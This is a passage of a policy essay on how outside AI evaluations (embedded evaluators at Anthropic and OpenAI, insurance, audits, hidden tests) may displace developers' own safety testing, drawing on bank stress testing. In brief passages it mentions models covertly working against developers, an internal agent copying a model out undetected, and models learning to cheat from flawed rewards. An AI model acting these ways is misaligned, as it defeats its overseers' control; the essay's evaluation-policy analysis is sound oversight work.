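On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea the same day and promised evaluators "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator can see which tests the developer runs and which it has dropped. If the companies keep their promises, these evaluators could provide much better evidence on whether outside evaluations displace developers' own testing.

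Anthropic began working with Accenture on September 18. Accenture's work includes testing models, their safeguards and whether they behave as intended. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic pays for this work itself, though it thinks pooled or government money should pay for such work in the long term. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". A developer that held to this would not drop a test because Accenture was running a similar one. But this is a statement of intent, which Anthropic made before the work had properly begun.

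In October Anthropic gave six METR employees the access it had promised. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except in a few excluded categories. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the access is meant to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own. Most of that gap is firm-specific information.

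Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared this arrangement with the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits in one respect, because resident examiners watch for risks as they develop, so a bank has no single test to copy, unlike with the Fed's published models. Anthropic should likewise have no single test to copy from METR's team. The more likely danger is that a firm avoids producing results it wouldn't want its monitor to see, as in Leitner and Yilmaz's model. Nobody has reported this at Anthropic, but it would be hard to detect even from inside.

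Anthropic has not given every evaluator these terms. Reuters reported that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. In November, METR reported on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models, and some people responded by calling for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A developer that expects outside findings to prompt calls for regulation has a reason to look for problems before outsiders do, but also a reason to give them less access next time.

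### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The three say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outsiders, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this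 as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. The researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI's research leaders replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said it had also found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", which they did not describe because the company generally keeps employment matters private. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said that many of OpenAI's researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Financial Express published their full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

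According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further. Neither side has published documents that would let an outsider decide which account is right.

On either account, OpenAI lost three people who worked on its safety research, and METR lost its main technical contact at the company. If OpenAI is right, outside reviews made it easier for its staff to break confidentiality rules, and enforcing those rules reduced the company's own capacity for safety work. But if the researchers are right, the company was resisting scrutiny, and that resistance, more than the outside work, caused the loss.

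The dismissals suggest a further danger, that helping outside evaluators could harm an employee's career. Neither version of events quite fits the four ways in which outside testing was expected to weaken a developer's own. Outside work did not use up the researchers' time, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI dismissed them because METR was now doing their job. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If he is right, some of them will avoid evaluators, who will then learn less about OpenAI's particular risks. Staff may also become less willing to record awkward results from the company's own tests.

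A law requiring outside evaluation could reduce this danger if it also protected the employees who take part. Without those protections, more employees would have to deal with outsiders under the same uncertain rules.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It linked them to its White House accord commitments, though it was also under strong public pressure by then. The table compares their terms with those of Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

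| Evaluator and host | Subject | Length | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Not stated | Much as between colleagues | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months | Approved employees; others on request | Redactions; OpenAI must attest to what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
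| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks | Researchers who can provide context | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Will publish some findings |

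These terms fall short of what Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. METR's second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope. If approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, Apollo's team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reported.

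Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees can point out what outsiders are missing. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with outside evaluators over time.

Limits like these may protect OpenAI's own testing in the short run, because fewer employees have to stop work to talk to evaluators. But they also make the evaluators less likely to learn about risks specific to OpenAI. Low displacement alone does not make an arrangement good, because a developer can achieve it by withholding information from outsiders.

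Goodfire's pilot comes closest to the reliance route. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire watches a training run, OpenAI may decide it needs fewer of its own people to do so. That could be a sensible use of scarce skills, but an outside evaluator would then have replaced some of the developer's own testing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows yet whether this will happen.

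Transluce's pilot is the most promising source of evidence on displacement because it covers OpenAI's own testing. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to review selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more access. OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

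The two organisations also intend to do a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. Transluce would get broader access and learn how test results affect decisions to release a model. It would have examined OpenAI's own tests twice within a few months, while other outsiders were working in the same building. A test that had disappeared by the second visit would be a sign of displacement, unless OpenAI had dropped it for an unrelated reason. An increase in the number of tests would be harder to interpret, because with broader access Transluce would find tests it had not been allowed to see the first time.

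## Design choices that preserve firm-specific testing

OpenAI and Anthropic gave their embedded evaluators very different terms, and a legislature that requires outside evaluation will have at least as many options. Some would preserve a developer's own testing much better than others. Most of the proposals are modeled on bank supervision, so their value depends partly on how closely AI developers resemble banks.

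### How far the bank comparison carries over

The Fed can measure a bank's losses from bad mortgages, failed trades and lawsuits in dollars of capital, so it can add them together, compare the total with the bank's own estimate, and compare one bank with another. AI models have no common measure of risk like this. If a model completes 40% of a set of simulated cyber attacks and answers 70% of a set of virology questions, the sum of the two figures would mean nothing, and neither figure measures the amount of harm.

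Even a single score may be unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to be sure a result applies outside the settings that evaluators tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks results are getting less accurate as evaluators move from testing single models to testing systems of several agents. An outside evaluator's score therefore deserves less deference than the Fed's estimate, and a developer has more reason to keep running its own tests as well.

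A bank's analysts also know that the Fed's scenario will arrive by mid-February and can plan the rest of the year around it, while AI developers release models every few weeks or months, on dates that change. The Fed can run its test from standard data forms without help from a bank's analysts, whereas AI evaluators often need the developer's engineers to get good results from the model. The bank evidence therefore probably understates how much staff time an outside test could take from an AI developer's own testing. It may overstate the danger of copying, since AI evaluators don't yet give every developer the same test.

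Kathryn Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that regulators could test banks rigorously in 2009 because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue any bank that did badly and couldn't raise money privately. Without some way to contain the damage, regulators hesitate to reveal bad news. If evaluators find a flaw in an AI model before release, the developer can delay the launch and fix it. The damage is harder to contain once millions of people depend on the model, and almost impossible to contain if anyone can download it. Officials who fear bad results are likely to set an easy test, and a developer learns little from preparing for one.

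The division of knowledge between supervisors and banks is the part of the banking comparison that applies best to AI. In a paper for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), Til Schuermann writes that supervisors always know less than the banks they supervise, except that they can compare banks with one another. Similarly, an evaluator who has tested several developers' models can see what is unusual about another developer's model, but only that developer knows what went wrong in its training.

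### Grading the developer's own tests

A law could protect a developer's own testing directly by requiring the developer to design tests for its particular risks and report them to reviewers for grading. Banks already do something similar in the Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP). Each bank works out which risks matter in its own business and how much capital it needs to cover them, and its supervisor judges the work. Insurers have a comparable duty, the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). For example, an insurer that covers many houses on one stretch of coast might model a hurricane that also bankrupts the company that agreed to share its losses.

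An AI developer would report which risks it thinks are specific to its model, which tests it ran or considered and dropped, and what it found. Reviewers would grade how likely the tests were to reveal problems, regardless of how well the model did on them. Managers would have a reason to pay for a manipulation test even if outside evaluators tested only for cyber and biological capability. The developer also couldn't leave a risk entirely to the outside evaluators.

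In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest that such a report might list the assumptions behind a developer's tests and justify them to outside experts. The developer might assume, for instance, that its testers have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test task couldn't do the real one another way, and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. The engineers who trained the model often know where these assumptions are weak. They may remember, for example, that it learned to refuse questions worded much like those in the test, so a low score shows little about its ability.

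Barnett and Thiergart would also halt development whenever a developer couldn't adequately justify its assumptions, and they think nobody can currently justify several of them for AI that acts on its own. The threat of a halt would give a developer a strong reason to sound more confident than it was. A regulator could ask for the list of assumptions without making a halt the consequence of inadequate justification.

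Another format is the reverse stress test used in banking, in which a bank starts with a loss, such as $20 billion, rather than a scenario such as a recession, and works out what could plausibly have caused it. Schuermann values this because it forces people to imagine scenarios they would otherwise miss. His example is a European Central Bank test of geopolitical risk, in which each bank looks for events that would cut its capital ratio by three percentage points. An AI developer could start from "an internal agent copied the model out of the company and no alarm went off", and its engineers would have to explain how that could happen. The answer would depend on the company's own permissions, logs and shortcuts, so another firm's answer would be of little use to it.

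There is some evidence that grading works. Wells Fargo fixed the problems with its shared services only after reviewers rejected its resolution plan, and Citigroup lost billions in market value when the Fed objected to its internal processes. But the paperwork could itself displace testing. The FDIC estimated that a large bank outside the biggest groups spends about 18,000 hours updating its resolution plan. A report a quarter that size would take an AI developer about 113 staff-weeks, more than the hypothetical testing team in the earlier example had for a whole release. A full report once a year, with a short update for each model, would be more realistic.

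According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), relying on developers' own tests has two problems: the public can't know whether different companies evaluate risks consistently, and the companies that build the models also decide what counts as passing. Grading would help with the second problem but not much with the first, so a regulator would probably want a common test as well.

The release decision should not depend on the developer's own results, either. European banks seem to have made their risk models more lenient when those models determined their capital requirements. EU insurance law avoids this incentive by not using an insurer's Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) to calculate its capital requirement. Reviewers' preferences are harder to guard against, because anyone who grades every developer's tests will come to favour certain kinds, and developers will learn which ones.

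### Auditing how a developer chooses its tests

A regulator can also leave the choice of tests to the developer and audit the process. The auditor would check how the developer decides what to test, whether the results reach the people who decide on a release, and whether they ever change those people's plans. For example, the auditor might pick three surprises at random from the training logs and check which tests the developer ran in response, which a developer can't prepare for by copying someone else's benchmark.

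*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the general argument for abstract requirements. A specific rule, such as one that prescribes the protocol for a cyber test, gives developers certainty and is easy to enforce, but it can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A principle, such as a duty to make models safe and secure, is harder to enforce but adapts better when the regulator isn't sure exactly what developers should do. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and probably adding more rules over time.

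They make this recommendation conditional on seven assumptions. One is that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, which is much the same reason for protecting firm-specific testing. Another is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Even if this is true, it may not be enough. The American institute that tests AI models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A regulator with so few resources might fall back on checklists whatever the law intended.

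METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an early form of this kind of audit, and at least the written questions probably took little of Anthropic's time. The Illinois audits will be narrower, and they may lead developers to promise less. A state minimum standard would help by limiting how vague developers' frameworks could be.

California may create such a minimum. Its expert group recommended in November 2026 that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing from training to deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations have no force unless legislators adopt them.

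The effect on developers' own tests would depend largely on how much the verifiers' procedures differ. A developer would struggle to copy several different procedures, but if all the verifiers settled on the same one, California would in effect have a standardised test. The state agency has until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for verifiers, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The agency could use these criteria to favour a variety of methods.

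### Insurance instead of prescribed tests

Gillian Hadfield, one of California's four experts, developed a version of the idea behind licensed verifiers. In her version, developers must pay for oversight from government-licensed private regulators. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay also published by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudged a developer's safety would then lose its own money.

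Insurance could protect firm-specific testing because the insurer doesn't have to prescribe any tests. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of insured damage, and doing more of its own testing would cut the chance to 1.5%. The insurer's expected loss would fall from $20 million to $15 million, so it could take up to $5 million off the premium. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a state policy report, makes a similar case for liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the companies. They are often "best positioned" to find cost-effective ones.

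An insurer may also pay for safety measures that no single customer would. In an example from a LawAI blog post, a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood gains more from fireproofing one house than its owner does. An insurer of several AI developers might likewise pay for test software they could all use.

These benefits depend on the insurer being able to see how well the developer tests. If it can't, it will charge careful and careless developers the same premium, and both will have less reason to test because somebody else now bears the loss. (In the earlier formula for the value of a test, insurance lowers H, the developer's cost of shipping a flaw.)

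CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that insurers of companies that use AI can't see which models those companies run or whether they have the controls they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never solved a similar problem. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG and two other insurers have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. To learn more about a developer, an insurer would have to send in evaluators, who would need much the same help from the developer's engineers as other outside evaluators do.

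### Comparing two sets of results

Schuermann wants banks and supervisors to build separate stress-test models and run them at the same time. A bank's model should capture its own business better, while a supervisor can draw on data from many banks. Banks tend to be more optimistic than supervisors, so the two results give a range that should contain the most plausible outcomes. *US Fed urged to curb reliance on its own stress-test models*, a Risk.net article, calls him an early architect of the Fed's test and reports his criticism that the United States bases the test's capital requirements on the supervisor's models alone.

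An AI developer and an outside evaluator could test for the same risk, publish both results and explain the difference. Suppose a model completes 12% of a set of biology tasks in the developer's test and 31% in the evaluator's. If the evaluator allowed fifty attempts and the developer only five, the developer has learned that its test didn't bring out the model's full ability. If the evaluator used a version that doesn't refuse requests, the safeguards may explain the developer's lower score. And if the developer had got the higher score because its engineers knew how to prompt the model, the evaluator might be underestimating other companies' models too.

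Under this design, a developer can't rely only on the outside evaluator, because it needs its own result to compare. The greater danger is that the developer will copy the evaluator's test, since that is the easiest way to avoid having to explain a difference. To prevent this, the rule could require the developer to submit its results before it sees the evaluator's. Some explanations would also have to stay out of the public report, because a full account of how an evaluator got a model to help with a pathogen would help anyone who wanted to make one.

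The American record is only somewhat reassuring. Banks' published loan-loss estimates did not noticeably follow the Fed's, but nobody can tell whether that was because of publication, the secrecy of the Fed's models or something else.

Outside tests are useful even to a firm that tests itself well, because they can be more extreme than the firm's own. Aikman (2026), in *Are stress tests still worth the stress?*, calculates that world growth in the Bank of England's 2021 scenario fell by about seven standard deviations, far beyond the shocks that banks typically use to calibrate their internal models. An AI evaluator might likewise simulate an attacker more determined than any the developer has faced.

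### Tests that developers can't predict

An evaluator could publish the risks it covers and a few sample tasks but keep the other tasks hidden and change them often, which would make the test harder for developers to copy. According to a commentary from Informa Connect, the Fed's decision to publish its models makes the Fed more accountable but "converts a test into a syllabus".

Hiding a test's details does little good if banks can predict the test anyway, as their macro hedges showed. Schuermann thinks using more than one scenario may be the most valuable change supervisors could make, and suggests three to five. In 2023 the Fed relied on a single scenario in which interest rates fell, as they usually do in a recession, while central banks were raising them steeply to fight inflation. Feldberg (2024), who covered several banks as a Fed analyst during the 2009 test, also urged Congress to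 favour multiple scenarios. An AI evaluator that always simulates a break-in at a company network would do better to vary the target as well as the tasks.

Changing the test tasks often takes a lot of staff time. If an evaluator draws 60 tasks at random from a pool of 300 for each evaluation, a developer that finds a way to record them will have seen about two-thirds of the pool after five evaluations. The evaluator could instead replace all 60 after each evaluation, but at two days per task, writing the new ones would take 24 person-weeks each time.

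A hidden test that can block a launch would also have the drawbacks of the Fed's secret models, including the due-process complaint and the staff time firms spend on guessing. Since 2015 the Bank of England has reduced such problems by running exploratory scenarios that don't affect capital requirements, and the Fed later did the same. An AI regulator could base release decisions on a published test and use hidden ones only to learn about the model. Developers would then have little reason to game the hidden tests, but they might also pay less attention to the results.

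*Stress Testing Governance* (2022), an article on official stress tests inside and outside finance, gives reason to worry about this. It describes how American agencies role-played a deadly pandemic spreading from China the year before COVID-19 and a hurricane striking New Orleans months before Katrina. Such exercises often did little to improve readiness, even when officials had imagined roughly the right disaster.

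### Taking less of the developer's time

A rule could require the evaluator to supply nearly all the labour and limit how much help it may demand from the developer. On the earlier assumptions, Apollo's six people at OpenAI might need anywhere from 10 to 35 person-weeks of help over four months. If the cap were 15 person-weeks, a team that needed one hour of help for every three of its own would use up its allowance after 45 of its 104 person-weeks. To make the allowance last, it would have to ask only about things it couldn't find in documents. The cap should count only the time of people who build or run the developer's own tests. Otherwise the developer could use up the allowance on meetings with lawyers and then refuse to answer awkward questions.

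A levy could pay for evaluators without letting any developer choose its own. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory insurance programme in which developers pay a risk-based fee for each large training run and independent experts model the risks. Trout recommends tying the fee to computing power, which is easier to measure than risk, but a fee based only on computing power would not reward a developer for testing more carefully. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators.

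California's experts suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors, but the money would go to a public computing service, which may not increase the number of evaluators.

At first, a levy would also have the same problem as Koivula and Tlaie's common fund, because the evaluators it funded would compete for developers' own testers. According to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), most of the researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. As the evaluators improved, developers would also be more tempted to rely on them.

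Governments could also accept one another's evaluations, as the US institute's arrangement with Scale AI was meant to allow. Developers could choose whether to use that service, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, but where outside evaluation is compulsory, sharing results could save them a lot of time. If three governments each required an evaluation that took 12 person-weeks of a developer's help, the developer would spend 36 person-weeks. If two of them instead accepted the third's evaluation and each needed only two person-weeks of help with extra questions, the total would be 16.

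If countries relied on one shared test, they would all miss whatever it missed, as banks do when they copy one model. Governments could keep much of the saving by sharing the preparation instead of the test. The developer would write one set of documents and build one test environment, where each government's evaluators could run their own tests.

Exemptions save the most time. Schuermann thinks the Fed strikes the right compromise by testing the largest banks every year and smaller ones every second year. For AI, California's 2025 policy report proposed thresholds based on a model's abilities and number of users as well as computing power, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Models similar to ones outsiders have already tested could also be exempt, as under the EU Code. A developer with eight releases a year, each needing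 12 person-weeks of help, would spend 96 person-weeks on outside evaluations. If five were exempt, it would spend 36 person-weeks and could not rely on outsiders to test those five.

However, exemptions can leave out the firms or models that most need testing. Informa Connect complains that the Fed tests 32 giant banks while regional lenders hold most of the concentrated risk in commercial property. An AI model can also resemble its predecessor on every benchmark but have learned to cheat from a flawed reward in training. The EU Code's condition about known differences between models helps only if someone at the developer connects the flaw with the risk. A regulator could therefore ask the developer to list what changed in training and which tests it ran as a result. The regulator could also evaluate one in five exempt models, chosen at random, which would add 12 person-weeks a year in this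 example.

### Evaluators inside the company

Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already admit outside inspectors. For AI developers, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. The developer could refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it must share with the evaluators. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and the developer would publish its plan for acting on them.

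Embedded evaluators give the developer no single test to copy, and they could notice if a team dropped a test because an outsider was running a similar one. If the evaluators might ask about any test, managers would have less reason to favour the few that a regulator grades.

Evaluators who are always present will probably take more staff time overall than occasional visitors, but perhaps less per question, because they already know the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues expect this familiarity to speed up investigations after an incident.

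Familiarity can also make evaluators less independent. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reported. The pressure should ease if the state assigns evaluators. Employees may need protection too, given the dismissals at OpenAI. California's experts would extend the state's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. But an employee who explains a test to an evaluator isn't necessarily whistleblowing, so a law might also need to cover ordinary conversations with evaluators.

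Even with employee-level access, embedded evaluators can't see the result of a test that the developer chose not to run. They would therefore be more useful if the developer were also required to test for its own risks.

According to UA.News, California's November report would require ongoing assessments with "sufficient access" to the models. Depending on how legislators interpret that phrase, it could mean much less than access to staff and internal messages.

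### How the designs compare

The table shows whether each design would increase or reduce displacement through each of the four routes. Entries marked "E" rest on at least some evidence from banks or AI developers, and those marked "A" rest on argument alone. The evidence is mostly about time and penalties. Examples include the FDIC's estimated hours, METR's questions to Anthropic, the safety researchers who helped with the review at OpenAI, and the cases of Wells Fargo and Citigroup. Nobody has compared AI developers' own testing with and without any of these designs.

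| Design | Staff time | Managers' attention | Copying the official test | Relying on the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the developer's own tests | More (E) | Less (E) | Unclear (A) | Less (A) |
| Audit how it chooses tests | Slightly more (E) | Unclear (A) | Less (A) | Less (A) |
| Require insurance | Unclear (A) | Less, if insurers can see the tests (A) | Less (A) | Unclear (A) |
| Publish and explain differences | More (A) | Less (A) | Less, if the developer reports first (A) | Less (A) |
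| Hide and change part of the test | Unclear (A) | Little change (A) | Less (A) | Little change (A) |
| Have evaluators supply the labour, with a levy and a cap on help | Less (A) | Little change (A) | Little change (A) | More (A) |
| Accept one evaluation in several jurisdictions | Less (A) | Little change (A) | More (A) | Little change (A) |
| Exempt small firms and similar models | Less (A) | Little change (A) | Little change (A) | Less (A) |
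| Embed evaluators | More (E) | Less (A) | Less (A) | Less (A) |
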